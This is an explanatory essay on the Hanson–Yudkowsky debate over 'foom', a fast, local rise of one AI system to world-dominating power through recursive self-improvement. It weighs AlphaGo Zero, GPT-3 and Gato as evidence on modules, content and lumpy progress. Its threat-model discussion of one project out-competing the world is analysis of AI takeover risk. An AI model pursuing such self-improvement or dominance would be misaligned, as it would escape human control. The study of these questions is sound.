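# How AlphaGo Zero and large language models changed the Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute over modules and general intelligence

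## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about in 2008

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate is a long-running argument about what intelligence consists of and whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. It began in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky then shared. Hanson teaches at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that then hoped to build a self-improving AI itself. People still return to the exchange because both sides have claimed support from later AI systems, from the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero (2017) to the language model GPT-4 (2023).

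Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in alternating posts through November and December 2008. In June 2011 they held a ninety-minute live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favoured Yudkowsky 45–40 before the debate and Hanson 33–32 after it, with many more people undecided at the end. Their book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) is the fullest record and collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later essays.

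Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a fast, local rise in one AI system's abilities, from minor to greater than those of the rest of the world combined. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, quotes a summary of Yudkowsky's position in which "fast" means weeks or hours, though he also wrote that a foom lasting two years would be enough for his argument. The rise would come from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each gain makes the next one easier. "Local" means that all this happens inside one project, which they illustrated with the image of a brain in a box in a basement.

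Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would matter enormously. Hanson also accepted that it might make the whole world economy grow much faster, but he objected to the word "local". According to a summary in the book, he gave a probability of under 1 per cent that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, while Yudkowsky gave a probability of over 10 per cent.

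### Architecture and content

Much of the argument was about architecture and content. Architecture is the overall design of a learning system, as opposed to what it has learned. Hanson used "content" to mean accumulated knowledge, skills and detail, including everything that human culture has built up. In 2011 he compared a mind to New York. He said someone could lay out a better-planned city in the desert, with the roads and subways in the right places, but few people would move there, because the thousands of particular things people do in a city are what make it good. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

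The line between "content" and "architecture" is blurry. Hanson said in the same debate that if a mind improved through a million small changes, he would call most of them content, even where Yudkowsky might call them architecture. So part of the dispute is about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large innovations rather than many small ones.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he thought was too recent for evolution to have built much new machinery in the brain. Scans show almost the same brain areas in both species, though some are larger in humans, whose brains are about four times the size. Yet only humans do science. Chimpanzees know some things that people do not, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a branch, but this extra content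 gives them no advantage in any science. He concluded that a fairly small change in architecture had made possible all the content that followed, which humans accumulated far faster than natural selection ever had.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) presents this as a dialogue between two observers who have watched life on Earth but have never seen an intelligence. The sceptic argues that because chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with hominids, they should do 95 per cent as well at whatever hominids learn to do with ideas, and the two species should trade. The believer can only guess why this might fail, suggesting that learning might compound during childhood or that a single missing part might make the difference between walking and flying. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he meant the analogy mainly as a guard against dismissing a forecast because it sounds absurd.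 The analogy does not show how likely AI is to repeat the pattern.

Hanson replied that a species boundary blocks the spread of useful genes almost completely, so chimpanzees could not acquire the ones humans had stumbled on. Between people, innovations spread through imitation and talk as well as through genes, so whoever has one first gains much less from it. He asked what barrier would keep one AI's discoveries from reaching other AIs.

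Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that the brain had modules, meaning parts specialised for narrow subtasks. Yudkowsky nonetheless rejected a future of many narrow AIs, each as good as a human in its own field and able to match a whole person only as a group. He thought a human skill was the end product of many modules passing information to one another, so an AI that could do biology research and nothing else would be like a global economy that made toasters but no dishwashers or light bulbs. He allowed an exception for chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion by inhuman means. But for work that calls for new hypotheses or long-range planning, he doubted that anyone could replace a person "without also having something that would be able to learn many different jobs".

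Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that about ten insights remained to be discovered, each roughly the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He was sure the number was not one or a thousand, and thought it was probably not a hundred. He reasoned partly from the genome, in which some 30,000 genes specify the whole body, including the brain. He took at least 90 per cent of its 750 megabytes to be junk. The genome's size does limit how much design evolution can have written into the brain, but not how hard that design is to find or how much a brain must learn after birth. Yudkowsky described the estimate as intuitive and hard to quantify, and at another point in the evening he told Hanson that one or two insights might be enough.

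### Hanson's case

As Hanson read the economics of innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements. His test case in 2008 was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computer tools to make better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It seemed the small group most likely to improve itself past everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

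Hanson thought AI research followed the same pattern. Older researchers told him that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones, and most successes had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. He wrote in 2011 that superintelligences will exist, but that their abilities "will come mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

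Hanson attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to culture. Language let early humans pass on what they had learned precisely enough for it to accumulate, and free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for it. Culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, then large ones, so a big difference in outcome need not mean a big difference in brain design. He expected the rest of us to easily outcompete a group of humans who were given better brains but left isolated in a forest.

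Hanson added that chimpanzees fail even at simple jobs because, like most animals, they will not take orders. This seems to me the weakest part of his answer. A tame chimpanzee might help out in a laboratory, but Yudkowsky had asked why no chimpanzee could do the science.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that something had changed with humans. That single event cannot show whose interpretation is right, because a small change in the brain may be what made culture possible. Hanson responded by asking how many more such changes remained.

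Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggests what he expected a content-heavy AI to look like. Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that could modify itself. Eurisko improved for a while and then slowed down, and Lenat concluded that it knew too little. His team therefore began entering common-sense knowledge into Cyc by hand, as logical statements that a program could chain together. For example, "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a relation between an entry for Bob and an entry for engineers. In 2008 Hanson praised the database's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import it.

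Yudkowsky proposed testing the system by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. He thought Cyc would keep a little simple mathematics and nothing about the real world. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Yudkowsky on this point. But Cyc's failure is much stronger evidence against typing knowledge in by hand than against the claim that a capable mind needs a great deal of knowledge from somewhere. Even the hypothetical AI Yudkowsky described at Jane Street began by gathering information from the Internet.

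### Thousands of modules, and what test scores can show

Hanson gave his fullest account of modules in 2014, in a blog post about *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that treats a fast local takeoff as a serious possibility. Hanson wrote that intelligence is just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He argued that evolution has packed the brain with well-honed modules, and that most tasks use many of them together. A system that performs or innovates well across a wide range of tasks "probably needs thousands of good modules". To out-innovate the world, a project would need much better versions of that many modules, and he could not see how a small team would produce them. He likened the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and picturing a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square.

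People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor behind this *g*. In 2011, Yudkowsky cited *g* as a sign that intelligence is not divided into small pieces. Hanson replied in 2014, in a single parenthetical sentence, that a common factor would appear even if the modules varied independently.

A small model shows why. Suppose that a mind has 100 modules, that the quality of each varies from person to person independently of the others, and that each has the same variance, *v*. Every task uses a random 50 of the modules, and a person's score on it is the sum of those 50 qualities. The variance of a score is then 50*v*. Two tasks have on average 50 × 50/100 = 25 modules in common, and only the common ones make the two scores rise and fall together, so the covariance is about 25*v*. The correlation is the covariance divided by the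 variance:

25*v* / 50*v* = 0.5

The overlap varies little between pairs of tasks (standard deviation about 2.5 modules), so nearly all pairs correlate at between 0.4 and 0.6. Ten such tests would produce one dominant factor, accounting for roughly 55 per cent of the variance, even though the mind has no general part. This result depends on tasks sharing many modules. If each task used only 10 of the 100 modules, the average correlation would drop to 0.1.

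In a mind of the opposite kind, each score is the sum of a general capacity shared by all tasks and a skill specific to that task, with equal variances. Any two tasks again correlate at 0.5, so a psychologist who had only the correlations could not tell the two minds apart. The psychologist would have to change something inside them. Improving a single module would help about half the tasks a little, while improving the general capacity would help every task.

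Human test scores are also limited because, as Yudkowsky stressed, everyone who takes the tests has essentially the same brain architecture. Differences between their scores are therefore poor evidence about what a different architecture could do. He called *g* "pretty weak evidence", and Hanson's arithmetic supports that assessment. But the arithmetic shows only that the correlations are compatible with a brain built from thousands of modules, not that the brain is built that way.

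### Three questions in one

The debate ran together three questions that are worth keeping apart:

- Does broad competence need many separately built parts, or can one learner acquire it?
- Does it come mainly from the learning method, or from human knowledge and computing power?
- Can one project pull far ahead of the rest, or will many stay close together?

Hanson expected AI to be made of many parts, to advance through knowledge and computing power, and to come from many projects at similar levels of progress. Yudkowsky expected one project to use a better method to build a single mind that could learn many jobs. The claims within each view fit together reasonably well, but none of them implies the others.

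A single learner, for instance, could have a simple, widely known design and owe nearly all its ability to content and hardware, meaning how much human knowledge it had absorbed and how much computing power its owners could buy. Hanson would then be right about content but wrong about separately built parts.

A superior learning method also does not guarantee a lead. A member of the Jane Street audience observed that one key idea leaks more easily than a vast database of linked knowledge. Hanson replied that a single decisive idea still favours the team that has it first, whereas teams that each have thirty private insights will tend to end up about level. Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on how long the idea stays secret.

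A mind made of many parts could also give one project a sudden lead. Hanson's own example was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain and run a model of it on a computer, copying all its modules and content at once. An emulation that is almost right is worthless, so the first team to get it fully right would jump from nothing to a working mind. If computing power were cheap by then, the team could run a great many copies very fast. Hanson thought computing would probably still be expensive then, but he conceded that this scenario fitted Yudkowsky's worries much better.

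Yudkowsky drew part of the same distinction in 2011, when he asked Hanson to separate the question of whether the potential for a far better mind exists from the question of whether that potential is centralised. Centralisation depends partly on facts about firms, such as how well they keep secrets and how often their staff change jobs. It also depends on whether one AI can use what another has learned, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this. Yudkowsky looked at the variety of AI designs in 2008 and expected knowledge and improvements to stay inside the system that produced them. He thought even two copies of the same program would form their own concepts of an apple and then struggle to exchange thoughts about it. Hanson expected the variety to shrink as AI became an industry and commercial pressure pushed everyone towards common standards, much as carmakers, filling stations and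 repair shops had become compatible.

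## AlphaGo Zero (2017) and how each side read it

Progress in the board game Go gave Hanson and Yudkowsky their first major new evidence. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. People have studied the game for thousands of years, but programmers never found good rules of thumb that a computer could use to judge a position. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, got around this with neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical parameters. Its program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1 in March 2016.

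One of AlphaGo's networks first learned to predict experts' moves from records of their games, and a second estimated who was winning. Engineers also hand-picked some of the board features the networks received. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games or hand-picked features and combined the two networks into one.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), the program repeats a single loop:

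1. The network takes in a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move (*p*) and an estimate of who will win (*v*). Its parameters start out random, so at first both are worthless.
2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulated continuations from the position. At each step it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. *U* is a bonus that rises with the network's probability for the move and falls as the search tries the move more often. The search therefore begins with the moves that the network rates as likely and shifts towards those that turn out well.
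3. The program picks its move according to how often the search visited each option (*π*). It plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner (*z*).
4. Training adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*. Formally, it minimises (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*, plus a small penalty on large parameters.

The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. Training teaches the network to propose those moves immediately, which makes the next search stronger. Even at the end of training, the final program was much stronger with search, with an Elo rating of 5,185 compared with 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75 per cent of games.

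The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for months. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0, playing on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, while its opponent used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days. That network won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

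AlphaGo Zero could play a match on four TPUs, but training it took more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, its 4.9 million training games would take about twelve years to play one after another, so about 1,500 searches must have been running at once to finish them in three days.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later played previously unknown variants more often. It was oddly slow to learn ladders, a type of capture that human beginners meet early.

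In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The program, AlphaZero, used the same network design and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, and started with only the rules of each game. It overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training and the champion shogi program Elmo after less than 2. In 100-game matches, it had 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo. *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning in games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

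### Yudkowsky's four inferences

In 2016, when it was hard to tell how strong AlphaGo was, Yudkowsky had already claimed that progress in Go supported his side of the debate. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), which he wrote during the match against Lee, includes his note that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the piece. The 100–0 result removed most of the doubt about AlphaGo's strength. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that events now looked much closer to his position than to Hanson's.

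Yudkowsky began with Hanson's view, as he understood it, that the sheer quantity of knowledge people had accumulated would stop any AI from gaining quickly in many fields at once. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries, and played better without it. Yudkowsky recalled saying that "our accumulated skills are crap", and thought the result supported that claim.

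Yudkowsky also pointed out that the better program was the simpler one, and that a single laboratory had built it. Hanson expected AI developers to depend on components from a market of suppliers, which would keep any one developer from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's chips or DeepMind's private skill at using published ideas.

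Yudkowsky's last point was about speed. Within two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far surpassing every human player. Most of his 2008 case had rested on recursive self-improvement, but none had occurred here. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing against itself, but it did not change the learning algorithm its engineers had written. He concluded that something resembling foom did not even need self-improvement, and that reality "held a more extreme position than I did".

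DeepMind's ratings support Yudkowsky's argument about design better than his argument about human knowledge. AlphaGo Master had nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's new design but kept the human games and handmade features. It was rated 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. So 1,119 of the 1,446 points gained came before the human knowledge was removed, though the comparison is rough because the training runs also differed. AlphaGo Zero did show that a program could play Go at that level without human knowledge.

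Silver and colleagues measured the effect of design more directly by training four networks on the same set of games. Switching to a residual network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two old networks into one added about 600 more. By the standard Elo formula, a 600-point lead means winning about 97 per cent of games. Both gains from architecture were large, but the first came from a published design already established in image recognition.

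Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice. He expected Hanson's side to fall back on the claim that the outside world is full of facts that take centuries to gather and that no AI could absorb quickly. He asked them to write this assumption down so everyone could watch for evidence against it.

### One more tool

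Hanson had answered the 2016 claim on his blog by comparing firms with nations. A firm can gain a lot from one secret innovation in one product. A nation combines the work of many firms that borrow from one another, so single innovations matter much less and growth is steadier. He argued that a program with near-human ability at almost every mental task in the economy would be like a nation in scope, while a Go program was more like a single product, so a small team's sudden success with one was not unusual for software.

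Hanson invited anyone who disagreed to assemble a dataset of software projects and innovations, and to show that some class of AI programs made broader and lumpier gains than the rest. People could then estimate the chance of a foom.

The request was reasonable, but the data could not include the decisive kind of program if nobody had yet written one. The comparison with nations also assumes that a program must be broad in the same way a nation is, which is what Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. A nation has broad abilities because many separate people and firms each hold some of them.

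Hanson replied in 2017, the day after Yudkowsky reposted his article on LessWrong, a discussion forum. He wrote that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that give superhuman results on particular tasks, such as linear regression, which predicts one quantity from others, and methods for sorting lists. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another of these tools. He had never said that people had found all such tools, only that "simple general tools just won't be enough". He argued that programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, in which the detail matters far more than the architecture.

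He granted that this could be wrong. With enough good tools, a few obvious combinations of them might do most tasks in the economy, and the team that found the last tool might then foom. He thought that neither view was easy to refute, and that the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that were both strong and broad, of which the human brain was arguably the only example.

A reader objected that Hanson was treating the result as almost no evidence. The reader argued that in Go a single tool had replaced one of those complicated combinations, and that tools could differ greatly in power. Hanson replied that he counted the result as going from *N* tools to *N* + 1. He compared it to a big terrorist attack. On the day it happens, such an attack is technically evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every quiet day is weak evidence that they are not, and over the whole period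 the two may cancel out.

That is a fair warning against reacting only to headlines, but it is less convincing if the new tool is of a different kind. AlphaZero, which followed about six weeks later, gave some reason to think the tool was different. Sorting is useful in many fields, but someone still has to write the rest of each program, whereas AlphaZero's method produced most of what engineers had previously put into a chess program by hand.

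### Physics, toolboxes and the complexity test

A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that natural selection never favoured skill at theoretical physics, chemistry or computer science, so humans cannot have evolved a separate module for each. These abilities came along with others that selection did favour. The commenter therefore expected AI to acquire them at about the same time.

Somebody answered that no plausible theory of modules has one for each profession. A toolbox has no single tool for building wardrobes, so a person making one uses several tools that each do a narrow job. This is close to Hanson's picture of modules. It greatly weakens the argument from physics, since a brain full of narrow tools could do physics without having evolved for it, but it is not evidence that the brain is actually built this way.

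A commenter called jprwg, who found Hanson's view more convincing but was unsure, wrote that the evidence would favour Yudkowsky if scientists agreed fairly confidently that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI systems had a long record of becoming more capable without becoming more complex. jprwg added that AlphaGo Zero might be part of such a trend, but that one case was weak evidence. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant kind of evidence. Another reader counted AlphaGo Zero as the third or fourth case, because neural networks had already had similar success with image recognition and Atari games.

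The complexity test is the most useful result of the exchange because both camps could apply it to later systems, but it needs a measure of complexity. One suggestion was the size of the finished program, which leaves open whether to count what the program has learned. If learned material never counts, a programmer could make any system look simple by relabelling most of its code as data. AlphaGo Zero is an easy case, since anyone with the short training program, the rules of Go and enough computing power could produce a similar network. A system that learns from a large body of human writing is harder to classify because some of its complexity may come from the text.

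### Hanson in 2019

Hanson returned to the subject in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He was "happy to admit" that AlphaGo was a lump and didn't fit a picture in which every team progresses equally at all times. But he thought it was no lumpier than other advances in seventy years of computing. He also recalled an analysis that found AlphaGo was ahead of the trend in Go programs over time, but in line with it after accounting for computing power.

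Hanson said that the clearest thing that would change his mind would be big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. As an AI researcher, he had seen many papers with a diagram of a new architecture, and he suspected that the good systems were good because people had put a lot of work into them. He proposed experiments that would vary the architecture and the effort separately. An architecture that improved results by 10 per cent would hardly affect when AI arrived or how suddenly, but one that made a system 10 or 100 times better could let one team suddenly leave the others behind.

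DeepMind's comparison of four networks was already a small experiment of this sort, and architecture made a big difference. But it covered one game, while Hanson was asking about systems with a much wider range of abilities, and Elo points do not translate into his multiples.

He also said that evidence of an important architectural difference between human and other primate brains would influence him. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, had moved towards Hanson on this point after reading the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Henrich reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of IQ-like tests, and do clearly better only at learning from others. McCluskey asked why a general improvement in intelligence would be so hard to see at that age. A better ability to learn may take years to show, but the finding fits Hanson's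 account of human success more naturally.

### What a closed game can show

Go is a poor test of whether broad competence needs many separately built parts. AlphaGo Zero showed that one network could learn openings, tactics and endgames without a component for each. But these all belong to a single game, in which every position is fully visible and a program can simulate any move perfectly. Silver and colleagues say that their approach applies most directly to two-player games of this kind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said in a 2018 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* that board games are fairly easy because the consequences of each move are so well specified, while the real world is much trickier. AlphaZero broadened the evidence from one game to three, but it used the same learning method to train a separate copy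 for each game, and nothing that one copy learned helped another.

The result is much more informative about where ability comes from. Hanson had expected it to come from content and computing power, but AlphaGo Zero needed a great deal of computing and no human content beyond the rules and a few facts about the board, such as its symmetry. One LessWrong reader guessed that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime. By that estimate, AlphaGo Zero played over a hundred lifetimes' worth of games in three days. It learned faster than people mainly because it could play so many games at once, not because it learned more from each one.

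Computing power also makes the chess result harder to interpret. Another reader, gjm, estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times Stockfish's processing power, and that Stockfish might have closed the gap with that much more. The estimate is crude, since it equates very different kinds of chip operation and guesses how much Stockfish would gain from each doubling of processing power. Still, it shows that the match did not separate the effect of AlphaZero's method from that of its hardware.

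AlphaGo Zero's independence from human knowledge does not necessarily extend beyond games. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article pointed out that people learn most of what they know from other people. Someone who has never been to China cannot work out facts about it without reading or hearing them, whereas everything about Go follows from the rules. Yudkowsky had predicted this fallback argument, and it was a good one, because the language models that came next learned from enormous quantities of human text.

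DeepMind pulled far ahead of other projects in Go, but it is less clear what held the others back. Few firms had much commercial reason to compete at the game, and DeepMind had unusual access to chips. It also published its method, so any lead that depended on the idea alone was unlikely to last. A foom also requires that being ahead at one thing helps a project get ahead at the next. Superhuman Go does not help a laboratory design chips or run a business, so even an enormous lead in Go need not give DeepMind an advantage in other fields.

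## GPT-3 (2020) and Gato (2022) as evidence for general capacity

AlphaGo Zero could not show whether one network can be good at many unrelated things, but two later systems tested this more directly. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, uses a single network for many kinds of language tasks. Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022, also plays video games and moves a robot arm.

### How GPT-3 learned

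GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Over a whole text, it minimises

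−Σ log *p*(token | all the tokens before it)

GPT-3's training objective, predicting the next token, doesn't refer to any particular task. But the web contains many passages in which somebody answers a question, adds up a bill or translates a phrase, and a network predicts these passages better if it can work out the answer, the sum or the translation.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 60 per cent of the training mix, a more selective set of web pages made up 22 per cent, and the rest was books and Wikipedia.

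Brown and colleagues mostly tested few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unfinished one for the network to complete. The network's parameters do not change. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning, which trains a model further on thousands of examples of one task.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, few-shot GPT-3 got 71.2 per cent right. The best fine-tuned system, which could also search 21 million documents for the answer, got 68.0 per cent. GPT-3 fell well behind the best fine-tuned systems on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, scoring 71.8 to their 89.0. One task was to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than chance on it. But with only 32 examples of each task, GPT-3's overall score narrowly beat that of BERT-Large, an older model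 fine-tuned on 125,000 examples.

GPT-3 was a single network with no parts built for trivia, translation or arithmetic, yet it was moderately good at all three. It is less clear whether it learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training, and Brown and colleagues deliberately left that open. The writer Gwern argues in *Scaling hypothesis* that making GPT models larger gave them an ability to learn from the prompt that nobody had designed into them. He suggests that small networks with little data rely on superficial or memorised patterns, whereas hard and varied problems can force a network to learn something deeper.

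Brown and colleagues could measure the effect of size because they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. When the models had to supply the last word of a passage, adding examples to the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy from 76 to 86 per cent but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 per cent. On most tasks performance rose fairly smoothly with size, but arithmetic improved abruptly between the second-largest model and the largest. Progress can therefore look steady on average and lumpy on a particular skill, even without new ideas.

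DeepMind's comparison of four Go networks had kept the data fixed and varied the design. Brown and colleagues instead reused the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, with one modification, and made it more than a hundred times larger. This closely matches Hanson's account of AI progress, in which old methods succeed once somebody can afford far more computation. GPT-3 also depended on a vast amount of human writing, which AlphaGo Zero had not needed. GPT-3 is better evidence for Hanson than for Yudkowsky about where ability comes from.

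### Kokotajlo's extension of the AlphaGo Zero argument

In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread Yudkowsky's 2017 article on AlphaGo Zero and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He said that a very simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power was beating all sorts of specialised algorithms without fine-tuning, and that a year later it had become substantially better just by getting bigger, with no sign of diminishing returns.

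The test scores support only part of this. GPT-3 beat specialist systems on some tasks and trailed far behind them on others, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. He proposed measuring average performance across many tasks without fine-tuning, and bet that GPT models were far ahead of everything else on that measure. This is a reasonable way to measure breadth, but few other developers were then trying to do well on it, so a large lead would be less surprising.

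Kokotajlo thought it was "less clear" whether one project had pulled far ahead. Returning to the question in 2021, he judged that GPT-3 had been about a year or two ahead and that another system had only just decisively surpassed it, though unpublished systems might have done so earlier. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests a real lead that did not last. The lead also did not compound as a foom requires, since other laboratories caught up despite GPT-3's advantage in text prediction.

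### The missing "Car Design Cortex"

In a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", because Hanson had expected AI to need training in many specific domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky recalled pointing out to Hanson that people have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. He added that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture, and generalised more, than even he had argued for.

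The blogger 1a3orn, who wrote *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, searched the debate book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find this argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, but it does not seem to be in the main record.

The nearest passage in the book is Yudkowsky's comparison of a narrow AI scientist to an economy that makes only toasters. As 1a3orn points out, Yudkowsky predicts there that a human-level AI will be broad, but not that its design will be simple. His estimate that about ten insights remained doesn't imply a simple design either. Rockets are complicated even though a few insights are enough to explain how to steer them.

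The cortex argument also has the same weakness as the 2017 argument from physics, since many narrow modules could design cars in combination.

Yudkowsky's description of Hanson is partly fair. Hanson did expect a broad system to need thousands of good modules, and nobody built thousands of modules for GPT-3. Training might have produced specialised parts inside the network, which would fit the idea that broad minds contain modules. Hanson's argument that a small team could never produce so many good modules would still fail, because the team would only have to build the learner. But anyone who took seriously what Hanson wrote in 2011 about content and computing power should not have been astonished by GPT-3.

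Yudkowsky was not especially impressed by GPT-3. He told Ngo that it combined "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and he suspected that adding more layers to such networks would not be enough to produce true general intelligence. If GPT-3's breadth came from a huge store of shallow patterns, it is weaker support for his side, because it is evidence that content can substitute for the deep general reasoning he had in mind. Ngo thought GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson, but he also saw it as evidence against Yudkowsky's view that strong reasoning goes together with pursuing goals in the world.

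### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2021

In another discussion, published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be much further from Hanson's position than his own was. He had been unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems", and by how fast those systems improved with more computing power.

In the same remarks, Yudkowsky conceded that he could now imagine developers scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without the recursive self-improvement he had relied on in 2008. Fast gains could come well before any foom, so he found it more plausible that AI would stay at interesting but not superintelligent levels "for a while". He was unsure whether this would help anyone.

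Yudkowsky had already said in 2017 that something like foom did not need self-improvement, but he then thought this strengthened his case. By 2021 he recognised that it also changes the likely sequence of events. A system that improves because its owners buy more chips needs money, electricity and time, and competitors can buy chips too. This differs from the scenario of a brain in a box in a basement. A later foom is still possible, since a system that has reached human level by scaling might then begin to redesign itself.

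Yudkowsky's "spectrum" also combines two questions: how simple a broadly capable system can be, and how much computing power matters. After GPT-3, he can fairly say that such systems turned out to be even simpler than he had expected. GPT-3 does not support a similar claim about computing power, because he had expected better algorithms to matter more than hardware.

One forum commenter objected to the spectrum between Hanson and Yudkowsky for a similar reason, saying that the success of deep learning was mostly unrelated to it and contradicted both men in different ways. GPT-3 fits this description fairly well. It lacked the separately built parts that Hanson expected, and its improvement over GPT-2 did not come from the sort of deep insight that Yudkowsky expected. In the same thread, one reader defended Yudkowsky's view that the distance from a dull person to Einstein is tiny, pointing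 out that AI had gone from subhuman to superhuman in chess, Go and other games in only years, or even months. The commenter replied that the speed of the full progression was not directly relevant, because Yudkowsky's claim was about how little of it lies between ordinary people and the best ones. The commenter added that AI usually moves fairly smoothly through that range.

### One network for 604 tasks

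GPT-3 worked only with text. In *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Reed, Żołna and colleagues applied nearly the same method to acting in games and in the physical world. They converted every kind of data into one sequence:

- Text becomes tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, as in a language model.
- Images become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small network converts into the same internal format as the other tokens.
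- Button presses become whole numbers.
- Joint torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints, range from −1 to 1. Gato divides this range into 1,024 equal bins and numbers them from 32,000 upwards, so a torque of 0.5 becomes token 32,768.

Gato treats a game or a robot's movements as a long string of observations and actions. It learns by predicting the next token, but only text and actions count towards its training loss. To start it on a task, a user normally supplies part of a successful demonstration. Gato then predicts the next action, a program translates the tokens back into a button press or a torque, and the result provides the next observation.

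Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Reed and colleagues kept it small so that it could control a real robot arm 20 times a second. Unlike AlphaZero, which needed a separately trained copy for each game, Gato uses the same parameters for all its tasks.

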